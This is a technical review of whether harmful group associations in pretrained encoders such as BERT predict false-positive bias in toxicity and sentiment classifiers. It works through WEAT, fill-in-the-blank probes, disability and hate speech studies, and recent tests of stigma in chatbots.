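# Harmful associations in pretrained language models as a predictor of classifier bias

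## What the associations are and what it would mean for them to predict bias

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large collections of text. It also learns which words tend to go together, and some of these associations link a social group to negative sentiment, violent crime, extremism or discrimination. Developers build text classifiers on such models, including filters that remove abusive comments from websites, and these filters sometimes misclassify text that merely mentions a group. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early versions of a toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A model's associations might indicate in advance where a classifier built on it will err. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is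 hard to settle because researchers measure associations in several ways and use the word "predict" in more than one sense.

### From pretrained encoder to classifier

Most of the founding studies used encoders, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained on about 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. Nobody labels the text at this stage. The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) at random. It replaces 80% of these with a blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network has to recover the original tokens from the words on both sides. It also has to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. The other encoder that recurs in this literature is RoBERTa, a retrained BERT. Liu, Ott and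 colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that the original was significantly undertrained and got better results from much the same design.

To make a toxicity filter, a developer takes the finished encoder and a set of comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the network's final vector for that marker, C, serves as a summary of the whole. The developer adds a single classification layer, a table of weights W with one row per label. Multiplying C by W gives a score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

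probabilities = softmax(C Wᵀ)

In the smaller BERT model C has 768 numbers, so with two labels the new layer holds 1,536 weights. The encoder beneath it holds 110 million. Fine-tuning, the training on labelled examples, then adjusts all of them, old and new, and takes at most a few hours on ordinary hardware. The recipe has lasted: a recent survey, *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), still describes adapting BERT as a matter of adding a small output layer. (Developers now also classify text by prompting much larger generative models, with no added layer at all.)

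Almost all of the finished classifier's weights therefore start at their pretrained values, so an association learned in pretraining could carry over into the classifier. But fine-tuning can change any of those weights. Devlin and colleagues note that the vector C is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

### Why the company a word keeps ends up in its vector

The idea behind these associations is the distributional hypothesis, which is older than neural networks and holds that the contexts in which a word appears capture much of its meaning. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) quotes the linguist J. R. Firth's version, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps".

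The mechanism is easiest to see in word embeddings, an earlier technology that gives each word one fixed vector. GloVe counts how often words appear within a ten-word window of each other in 840 billion tokens of web text, then compresses those counts into 300 numbers per word. Two words get similar vectors when they appear near the same other words. They don't have to appear side by side, though words that often do tend to have similar neighbors.

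BERT learns similar associations by predicting missing words. Suppose the training text contains many sentences in which a storm or hurricane destroyed a harbour. When "destroyed" is blanked out, the network has to predict it from either subject, and each correction to its weights pushes the internal vectors for "storm" and "hurricane" towards each other. Now suppose that a group's name appears mostly in crime reports. The same corrections push its vector towards those of crime words and make BERT more likely to predict crime words in a blank beside the name. The training procedure does not distinguish prejudice from fact. Unlike GloVe, BERT computes a word's vector afresh in each sentence, so a researcher measuring these associations cannot look up a single vector for "Muslim" or "gay".

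### Three ways to read an association

**Vector similarity.** The standard instrument is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, from 2017. Its inventors, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

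s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The test statistic is the sum of these scores over X minus their sum over Y. Most papers report the effect size instead:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A toy example with invented similarities shows the arithmetic. The targets are two flowers and two insects. Set A contains "love" and "peace", and set B contains "filth" and "poison".

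| Word | cos with love, peace | Mean | cos with filth, poison | Mean | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| tulip | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| wasp | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| flea | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.40. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.206, so the effect size d is about 1.94. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), a draft of the same study, gives the maximum as 2.0. The significance test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the resulting statistic exceeds the real one. Four words allow only six such divisions, so the most extreme one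 would occur by chance one time in six, and the toy result could easily be chance. With 25 flowers and 25 insects, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 in GloVe, with a p-value below one in ten million. European American first names were more associated with pleasant words than African American ones were, with an effect size of 1.41.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) prints the WEAT formula with maxima where the means belong. This is presumably a slip, since the paper's text describes mean similarity. The test itself is also open to doubt, because its results shift with the choice of word lists and with how frequent the words are in the corpus. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution because Ethayarajh and co-workers proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates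 bias.

Since BERT has no fixed word vectors, May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended the test to whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into templates such as "This is Katie." or "Jamel is here." and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. On the names test, BERT scored only 0.05 on sentences, against 0.52 for averaged GloVe vectors. May and colleagues warn that this doesn't show BERT is free of the association, because SEAT can detect bias but can't rule it out. They also had reason to doubt the test itself, since two versions that should agree, one pairing gender with mathematics and art and the other with science and art, gave BERT p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14. They suggest that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for such encoders. Another problem was probably that they represented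 each sentence by BERT's vector for the opening marker, which means little before fine-tuning.

**Fill-in-the-blank predictions.** Another approach uses BERT to fill in blanks, as it was trained to do. Hutchinson and colleagues gave it sentences of the form "a deaf person is ___", took the ten words it ranked highest, and had a separate sentiment classifier score each word in the sentence "A person is ___". The neutral sentence matters because the word "deaf" could itself affect the sentiment score. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) did much the same with RoBERTa, but used the top twenty words and excluded any that named an identity group on its list.

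A variant compares probabilities directly and corrects for how likely each word is when the occupation is hidden. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.60 and "he" a probability of 0.30 in "___ is a nurse", but 0.20 and 0.60 when "nurse" is also hidden. Including "nurse" triples the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", so the bias score is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8. Without the correction, the score would be log 2, or about 0.7, and would miss most of the shift. Fill-in-the-blank scores are closer than cosines to what the model does, but they are affected by quirks in the templates and, when they use sentiment, by the second classifier's errors.

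**Concept directions.** The remaining method treats an idea as a direction in the model's internal space. In the simplest version, a researcher averages the internal vectors for many negative sentences and subtracts the average for many positive ones. For example, in two dimensions, if the negative sentences average (3, 1) and the positive ones (−1, 1), the difference is (4, 0), so the first axis measures negativity. A sentence naming one group at (2, 5) then scores 2 on negativity, and a sentence naming another group at (0.5, 5) scores 0.5. Other versions fit a classifier to the two sets, as the TCAV method does, or find the direction in which paired examples differ most.

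A researcher can also use a direction to change the association. Subtracting the part of a vector that lies along the direction leaves the rest unchanged, so if the direction is the first axis, (2, 5) becomes (0, 5). SENTDEBIAS, a method that Steed and colleagues applied to RoBERTa, removes a few such directions at once, and they added a multiplier so that they could strengthen the association as well as weaken it. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the choice of examples. If the negative sentences also happen to be longer, angrier, or more often about politics, the direction will partly reflect those differences.

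### Errors on harmless text

An intrinsic measure scores the model itself, before it is applied to a task. An extrinsic measure scores how a system behaves on its task, usually as a gap in performance between groups. Dixon and colleagues say a text classifier has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They distinguish this from unfairness, which depends on how the classifier is used. Suppose a classifier gives inflated scores to comments containing the word "gay". If a website deletes high-scoring comments, people who use the word are disadvantaged. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same people might see their comments appear sooner.

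For a comment filter the error to watch is the false positive, a harmless comment that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the number of harmless comments flagged divided by the number of harmless comments. Take two invented groups, P and Q:

| Group named in the comment | Harmless comments | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Q | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

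The filter makes more mistakes about Q in total, but it is four times as likely to remove a harmless comment about P. The gap between the two false positive rates is nine percentage points. To compare dozens of identity terms, Dixon and colleagues add up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. Here the overall rate is 108 out of 2,400, or 4.5%, and the differences are 7.5 points for P and 1.5 for Q, which also add up to nine.

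This gap is one form of a general principle called equality of opportunity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had decisions such as loans in mind. They write Y for the truth and Ŷ for the prediction, with 1 standing for the favourable outcome, and require that

P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1) is the same in every group.

People who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. For a comment filter, the same principle means that harmless comments should be equally likely to stay online in each group, so the filter's false positive rates should be equal. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) applies the principle to a toxicity filter in this way. Hardt and colleagues also define equalized odds, a stricter standard under which the filter must catch the same share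 of toxic comments in each group as well.

Papers define these terms differently. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues count hate speech as the positive class, so for them equality of opportunity concerns the share of hateful posts that a system catches. They also use predictive parity, which compares precision, the share of flags that are correct, although the formula their appendix gives for it is the condition for equal false positive rates. Precision can be equal even when false positive rates are not. Suppose that the filter in the table also correctly flags 432 toxic comments about P and 540 about Q. Then 432 of its 480 flags for P and 540 of its 600 flags for Q are correct, so precision is 90% for both groups, but the filter still removes harmless comments about P at four times the rate for Q. This can easily happen to a group that attracts a lot of abuse.

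Even a well-defined gap depends on choices unrelated to the model. Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. If harmless comments about P score between 0.4 and 0.6 and those about Q between 0.2 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 produces a large gap and a threshold of 0.7 produces none, even though the scores are the same. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes measures that need no threshold. One is the probability that a harmless comment naming the group scores lower than a toxic comment that does not name it. The gap also depends on which comments are used for testing, and *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019) warns that this choice can change the result considerably. All of these measures treat the human labels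 as correct, which is a strong assumption when the annotators may share the prejudice being studied.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the claim that links the two kinds of measure. It holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over into its behaviour after fine-tuning, where they can cause task-specific harm. They also mention what they call a weaker version, in which the pretrained model at least mostly determines the downstream harm.

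The argument for the hypothesis is that fine-tuning starts from 110 million pretrained weights and adds only 1,536 new ones, using labelled data that may contain few examples of any given group. When that data provides no information about a word, the classifier has little to rely on except what the model learned in pretraining. But classifiers often learn many associations from the labelled data itself. In the Wikipedia discussion comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and they traced their classifier's false positives to that imbalance.

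The association and the classifier's errors could also rise and fall together without either affecting the other. People in the same culture write the books and web pages used for pretraining and the labelled comments used for fine-tuning, so a group that people insult online will be portrayed negatively in both.

### What "predict" can mean

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues observe that WEAT began as an indicator that human biases leave traces in text, and became a predictor of bias by "a somewhat muddy logical journey". Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions that need different evidence as if they were one.

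The group question is which groups a single classifier will treat worse, given its encoder's associations. A researcher scores many identity terms on the intrinsic measure, records the classifier's false positive rate for each, and checks whether the scores and rates are correlated. Steed and colleagues, for example, used 50 terms in toxicity detection. A correlation would help an auditor decide which groups to test first.

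The model question is whether an encoder that shows a stronger association than another will also produce a more biased classifier. A developer choosing an encoder wants to know this. Each model is one data point, no matter how many identity terms went into its score. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) tested this on 19 models and found that the two kinds of measure do not necessarily correlate.

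The intervention question is whether changing the strength of the association, and nothing else, causes the classifier to behave differently. Every proposal to reduce classifier bias by removing harmful associations from the encoder depends on the answer being yes.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. The association score is the average negativity of the words a model fills in the blank with, and each classifier learns from the same labelled comments.

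| Model | Association, P | Association, Q | False positive rate, P | False positive rate, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% | 3% |
| Encoder 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | 4% |
| Encoder 1 with its association for P reduced, then fine-tuned | 0.2 | 0.2 | 12% | 3% |

Within each of the untouched encoders, the group with the worse association also has more of its harmless comments flagged, so the associations predict which group faces more of these errors. But the first encoder has a wider gap in associations than the second (0.4 against 0.2) and a narrower gap in error rates (nine points against eleven). Evening out the associations in the first encoder does not change its errors. A study that reported only the first row, or only the correlation across terms, would mislead readers about what debiasing could achieve.

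An experiment can address more than one of these questions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compare hundreds of trained models, as the model question requires, but they created the variation by deliberately debiasing and overbiasing word embeddings, so their evidence also bears on the intervention question. Interventions also differ in timing. Changing an encoder before fine-tuning tests whether a bias in the classifier comes from pretraining. Changing an internal direction in the finished classifier tests whether the classifier relies on that direction when it scores a comment, wherever the direction came from. The two tests could well give different results, for example if the classifier relearns from the labelled comments an association that had been removed from the encoder.

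## Disability, negative sentiment and gun violence

In 2020, Hutchinson and colleagues at Google looked for bias against disabled people in how two commercial classifiers score sentences that mention a disability, in which words BERT supplies after such a mention, and in which topics come up when people discuss mental illness online. They found an unfavourable pattern in all three. That agreement makes the bias transfer hypothesis look plausible, although the agreement weakens when the figures are broken down by type of disability.

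### Scores that rise when a sentence names a disability

The toxicity classifier was Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores the toxicity of a short text from 0 to 1. "I am a person" scored 0.08 and "I am a tall person" 0.03. "I am a blind person" scored 0.39, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Mentioning mental illness raised the score even in a supportive sentence, from 0.14 for "I will fight for people" to 0.54 for "I will fight for people with mental illnesses".

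Sentences this short give a classifier little other information. For a broader test, Hutchinson and colleagues collected 56 phrases for disability and used the guidelines of three US organisations to sort them into recommended ones ("a person with depression") and non-recommended ones ("an insane person"). They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase, and measured the change in toxicity score. Recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 on average and non-recommended phrases by 0.057.

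The first figure is much smaller than the 0.54 increase in the example about mental illness. An average shift that small would push few comments over a threshold, though it may combine large rises in some sentences with falls in others. The second figure is partly what a toxicity filter should produce, since the non-recommended list includes insults such as "a cripple". These shifts are not false positive rates, because nobody labelled the altered sentences as toxic or harmless and the test used no threshold.

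Researchers at Pennsylvania State University later turned this kind of substitution into a reusable test. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, introduced the BITS corpus, a set of template sentences such as "I have a ___ friend". The final version, which Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) published in *Automated Ableism*, has 1,920 sentences. It compares clinical terms ("hearing loss"), terms common on social media ("deaf", "mentally handicapped"), terms for people without disabilities ("neurotypical") and everyday adjectives ("great").

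Venkit and Wilson ran the test on two versions of Toxic-BERT, an open toxicity classifier. The social media terms raised the score by 0.06 in one version and 0.10 in the other, while clinical terms raised it by 0.01 in both, no more than terms like "neurotypical" did. The gap was wider in real posts from Reddit and Twitter. Posts with the social media terms averaged 0.48 and 0.25, against 0.07 and 0.04 for everyday adjectives. These posts are less varied than their number suggests, since Venkit and Wilson derived 4,201 altered versions from 211 originals. As in the Google study, the choice of words mattered a great deal. But the social media list mixes dated terms with ordinary ones like "deaf" and "blind", so its average doesn't show which terms raise the score.

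VADER, one of the four sentiment tools in the same audit, has no pretrained encoder. It rates text using a list of positive and negative terms and some rules. Yet it scored sentences 0.25 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when they contained a clinical term, the largest drop Venkit and colleagues found in any tool. The clinical terms include "depression", "hearing loss" and "attention deficit disorder", and the word list probably counts "loss" and "deficit" as negative wherever they occur. A classifier can evidently penalise mentions of disability without inheriting anything from a language model.

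### The words BERT supplies

Hutchinson and colleagues had the encoder BERT fill in blanks in sentences about "a person", friends and relatives, using only the recommended phrases for disability. They then put BERT's words into a neutral sentence and scored them with Google's sentiment tool.

That precaution mattered because the tool was also the second classifier in the study, and it gave lower scores to text that mentioned disability. For example, recommended phrases for Down's syndrome lowered the score by 0.14 on average.

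Negative words made up 18% of the words BERT predicted after "a person without a disability". The share was higher for most types of disability, reaching 35% for phrases about mobility. The most common negative word was "punished", which BERT predicted in 29% of the sentences that mentioned a disability, followed by "forbidden", "cursed" and "banned". Some of this may come from the template, since "a blind person is ___" reads like the start of a law or a proverb. The sentiment tool also gave some odd ratings, such as counting "registered" as negative.

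The study's appendix makes it possible to compare BERT's share of negative words with the average change in the two classifiers' scores, which the main text does not do. The table shows this comparison for recommended phrases only. A rise in toxicity or a fall in sentiment is unfavourable.

| Type of disability | Negative words from BERT | Change in toxicity | Change in sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
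| Mobility | 35% | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Cerebral palsy | 34% | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Short stature | 34% | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Sight | 29% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Hearing | 28% | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Physical | 23% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Unspecified | 20% | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Mental health | 19% | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Chronic illness | 19% | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Epilepsy | 16% | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cognitive | 14% | 0.00 | −0.02 |
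| Down's syndrome | 9% | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| No disability | 18% | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The table gives no evidence that BERT's associations predict which disabilities a classifier treats worst. Across the twelve types of disability, the correlation between BERT's negative words and the change in toxicity is about −0.1. The correlation with the drop in sentiment is about −0.2, the opposite of the expected direction. Down's syndrome drew the fewest negative words from BERT but had the largest drop in sentiment. With only twelve rounded averages, some based on a single phrase, the data can't rule out a real relationship.

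Two follow-up studies found that BERT's words were slightly more negative when a sentence mentioned disability in general. Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021), in *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*, replaced "is" with fourteen verbs such as "has", "leads" and "feels", and added words for race and gender identity. On the sentiment scale from −1 to 1, BERT's words averaged −0.013 when the sentence mentioned no identity and −0.088 when it mentioned a disability. Sentences that named a disability, a gender identity and a race together averaged −0.030, which was not significantly different from the sentences with no identity, so the negative effects did not add up across identities. Hassan and colleagues removed about 61% of BERT's words by hand as ungrammatical or meaningless, and their judgements could have affected such small differences.

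The other follow-up, *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2022), tested BERT, the text generator GPT-2 and eleven sets of word embeddings. It tested the embeddings by adding and subtracting word vectors. "Good" plus "disabled" minus "non-disabled" gave a result near "bad", while swapping the two disability terms gave one near "great". The sentiment of the words BERT and GPT-2 produced fell by 0.06 after disability terms and rose by 0.01 after terms such as "neurotypical". In most of the embeddings, however, both kinds of term lowered sentiment, often by nearly the same amount (0.13 and 0.10 in the Google News embeddings). Venkit and colleagues suggest that people mostly use words like "non-disabled" when discussing disability, so both kinds of term appear near the same words. Adding and subtracting vectors may also tend to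 move a common positive adjective towards a less positive word, whatever the terms.

### Guns, drugs and homelessness

To study the text itself, Hutchinson and colleagues used online comments that Jigsaw had released for a public competition. Annotators had checked 405,000 of them for mentions of disability. Only mental illness was mentioned often enough to study, in 4,889 comments. Annotators had labelled 21% of these toxic, compared with 8% of comments in the whole collection.

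To find out what else people talk about when they mention mental illness, the researchers compared word counts in comments with and without such a mention. They made both groups half toxic and half harmless, so that a word would not stand out merely because it is common in abuse. They then gave each word a log-odds score. If a word makes up *a* of the *m* words in one group of comments and *b* of the *n* words in the other, the basic calculation is

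log-odds ratio = log( a ÷ (m − a) ) − log( b ÷ (n − b) )

score = log-odds ratio ÷ standard error, where the standard error is roughly √(1/a + 1/b)

Suppose "homeless" appears 300 times in 400,000 words about mental illness and 100 times in 400,000 other words. The log-odds ratio is log 3, or about 1.1, and dividing it by the standard error of about 0.115 gives a score of about 9.5. A word that appears three times in one group and once in the other has the same ratio but a standard error of 1.15, so it scores only 0.95. A score above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. A high score is strong evidence that the groups differ, but the difference may be small. The full method also adds a small amount to each count, which keeps rare words from producing extreme values.

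In the real comments, "homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4 and "drugs" 6.2. Words about care scored in the same range, with 9.7 for "help" and 9.6 for "treatment". The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers repeated the 1,030 toxic comments about mental illness at random until they had 3,859. A single angry comment about guns could therefore count several times. The topics are still believable, since public debate after shootings often turns to mental health.

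The 21% toxicity rate matters more for classifiers than the association with gun violence. A system trained on these comments could learn from the labels alone that mentioning mental illness is a sign of toxicity, as happened with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used. Some of those labels will be right, because people do use mental illness as an insult. But a classifier that relies on these words will also flag people describing their own diagnosis.

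### Three levels without a chain

The text, encoder and classifier in the Google study do not form a causal chain, because they were not each built from the one before. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, while the word counts come from Jigsaw's comments. Perspective was a separate product, and Jigsaw did not document its data sources or annotators. The researchers also did not run an intervention, such as weakening BERT's associations and training a classifier on the result, so the study cannot show whether such a change would affect the classifier's bias. They say only that the topics in the text "may be contributing" to the bias in the models.

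Mental illness, the one disability with evidence at all three levels, shows how loose the fit is. Its company in the text is grim, and "I am a person with mental illness" got the worst of the example scores from Perspective. But BERT's words for it were negative 19% of the time, against 18% for people without a disability. In the encoder the expected association is nearly absent, at least on this measure. (BERT may still link mental illness to violence in ways that the sentiment of ten adjectives would miss.)

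A study of emotion detection comes closer to tracing bias from pretraining text to a classifier. In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?*, Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2023) searched Wikipedia and an open version of the book collection, the two sources of BERT's pretraining text. They counted how often words for anger, fear, joy and sadness share a sentence with words for a race, gender or religion. They repeated the count in 10,030 labelled examples from a competition on emotion in tweets, fine-tuned BERT on those examples, and tested the classifier with pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named.

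The emotion words near racial terms differed little by race in the pretraining text. In Wikipedia, anger words made up 10.7% of the emotion words near African American terms and 10.4% of those near European American terms, and the other emotions were as evenly matched. In the labelled examples, the figures were 52% and 23% for anger, 13% and 34% for joy, and 24% and 12% for sadness. On sentences adapted from a crowdsourced collection of stereotypes, the finished classifier gave higher joy scores to sentences about European Americans and higher sadness scores to those about African Americans, as in the labelled examples. Its anger scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, although anger was the most uneven emotion in the labelled examples and the paper's title suggests a difference.

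This pattern suggests that the racial gaps come more from fine-tuning than from pretraining, but the evidence is thin. The percentages for African American terms in the labelled data are all multiples of 1/46, so they probably rest on a few dozen mentions. Kadan and colleagues also did not measure BERT's associations before fine-tuning, which are central to the hypothesis. For religion, the effects of the two stages can't be separated, because joy words accompany Christian terms more often than Muslim ones in both the pretraining and fine-tuning text. The classifier assigned the label "joy" to one of these two groups less than half as often as to the other.

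The result also depended on the test sentences. The emotion that BERT predicted barely differed by race or between men and women on template sentences from BITS, but it differed clearly by race on the crowdsourced sentences. BITS templates often name the emotion ("My ___ friend made me feel enraged"), which makes it easy to classify.

### The end of Perspective and the move to chatbots

Nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective part of the Google study after December 31, 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Exact replication was already impossible, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a check in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic in the same collection. The score of 0.62 for a person with mental illness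 therefore belongs to one unrecorded version. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but researchers can't use the archive to score a new sentence with one phrase changed.

Their review of 241 papers also describes how a biased classifier could help to produce a biased pretrained model, the reverse of the direction that the hypothesis proposes. Developers have used Perspective to remove toxic text from pretraining data. If the filter wrongly flags harmless comments that mention a group, those comments are removed too, and the next model is trained on less ordinary talk about that group. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative and the library that supplies Toxic-BERT, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and carries a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities.

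Re-tests from 2025 and 2026 have mostly used generative models. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) put 234 everyday questions to 21 models, then asked each question again with nine types of disability written in. They report that between 50% and 62% of the answers about disability were more negative in tone by at least their 5% margin. However, this measure counts only the answers that got worse, and nearly half would get worse if tone varied at random from one answer to the next. The tone scores also came from VADER, applied to answers that would often name the disability, so the study lacks the protection that the neutral sentence gave in 2020. The evidence is stronger for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Paired tests found that its answers about visual impairment were significantly worse, and a closer reading found plain errors such as advice about wheelchairs.

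Later language models still link mental illness with danger. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, adapted a US survey that asks people, for example, whether they would work closely with a fictional person who has symptoms of mental illness. Models including GPT-4o showed stigma, most of all towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, and larger models did not reliably show less. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), a team at the online therapy company BetterHelp, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*. They found considerably more stigma in the models' written reasoning than in their multiple-choice answers. One model treated a man who hears voices as a risk around other people, though the description mentioned no violence. Two clinical psychologists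 drew up a list of recurring patterns of stigma, which includes assuming violence. They agreed well on severity, but that agreement covers only 49 of 100 passages, because the team had dropped the mildest cases and some that arose only when a model played a therapist.

None of this shows how a classifier built on these models would treat a harmless comment about schizophrenia. Toxicity scores may also be largely unrelated to stigma. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) compared human judgements of stigma with the output of ready-made classifiers. Stigmatizing texts got higher toxicity scores than non-stigmatizing ones only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and neither sentiment nor hate speech predictions were significantly related to stigma. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harm to disabled people, relies on annotators with lived experience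 because earlier work had found that models underrate such harm compared with disabled raters. A filter can therefore flag a deaf person's description of themselves and still pass a comment that deaf readers find demeaning.

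## Word-association tests and errors in hate speech detection

The Google study of disability measured associations in one system and bias in another. Two later studies looked for a link between associations and bias in systems the researchers had trained themselves, and their results seem to conflict. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues strengthened and weakened associations in word embeddings and found no reliable change in the errors of systems built on them. A team at the University of Southern California found that hate speech classifiers wrongly flag more posts about groups that ordinary language portrays as cold and incompetent.

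### Making embeddings more and less biased

Much research on bias assumes that lowering an embedding's score on WEAT, the word-association test, makes applications that use it fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, but knew of no research confirming this assumption.

They tested it on two kinds of word embedding. Word2vec learns one vector for each word by predicting the words around it. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the short strings of letters it contains, so words that share strings, such as "child" and "childish", have related vectors. The team trained both kinds on Wikipedia or on tweets, measured them with WEAT, and then altered them by two methods.

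The first method changes the training text. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype in the resulting embedding, while deleting some like "She was a talented analyst" strengthens it. The team always deleted less than 5% of the text. The second method, the Attract-Repel algorithm, adjusts the word vectors after training. To weaken the stereotype, it moves "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper", and to strengthen the stereotype it does the reverse. Each alteration produced a new embedding with its own WEAT score, and the team trained a new system on each embedding.

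The vectors stayed frozen while the system was trained on its task, so "she" could not move back towards "housekeeper" as it could in a fine-tuned BERT. The layers above the embedding could still learn to compensate, but this set-up should favour the bias transfer hypothesis.

The tasks were hate speech detection in English and Spanish, and coreference resolution (working out which noun a pronoun refers to) in English. The coreference test used WinoBias, which contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", each paired with a version in which the pronoun has the other gender. A biased system is more accurate when the pronoun fits the stereotype. For English hate speech, the team labelled 10,000 test tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither. They then correlated the WEAT scores with the gaps between groups in precision (the share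 of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the system flags).

The Spanish tests needed new word lists because an earlier team had translated WEAT literally, keeping English names such as "Amy", which sound upper-class in Spanish. Almost all the translation's nouns for science and for art were also grammatically feminine, like *ciencia* and *novela*, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

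No test existed for bias against migrants, so the researchers made one. It checks whether names typical of migrants are closer to unpleasant words than other names are. The names came from a 2013 study in which 40 people with higher education judged the prestige of 60 first names, so the test measures social class and treats it as a sign of migrant status. It also suits Twitter poorly, because people there mostly refer to each other by account name.

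### Results by task

| Task | All altered embeddings together | One method of alteration at a time |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for word2vec, in precision and recall; none for fastText | Mostly the same |
| English hate speech, gender | None | Recall: positive with Attract-Repel, negative with deleted sentences; precision: none |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Moderate negative correlation for fastText in precision; otherwise none | No positive correlation |
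| Spanish hate speech, migrants | None | Positive for fastText in recall with deleted sentences; negative for word2vec in precision |

WEAT is not a dependable predictor, because the table does not show a clear positive correlation in every row. Only coreference comes close, and there WEAT and WinoBias measure nearly the same thing. Both measure how strongly gendered words are associated with careers, so moving "she" towards a male-dominated occupation directly helps a system link the two. FastText may have failed to show the pattern because changing one word's vector also affects the words that share its fragments.

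The English hate speech results are the strongest evidence against WEAT as a predictor. A higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in recall when Attract-Repel was used to change the embedding, but with a smaller gap when the embedding was changed by deleting sentences. A fall in the score alone therefore does not show whether the detector has become more or less biased.

Even before any alteration, the precision gap between hate against men and hate against women depended on the embedding. Precision was 10 points higher for hate against men with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. Recall was 6 points lower for hate against men with both embeddings.

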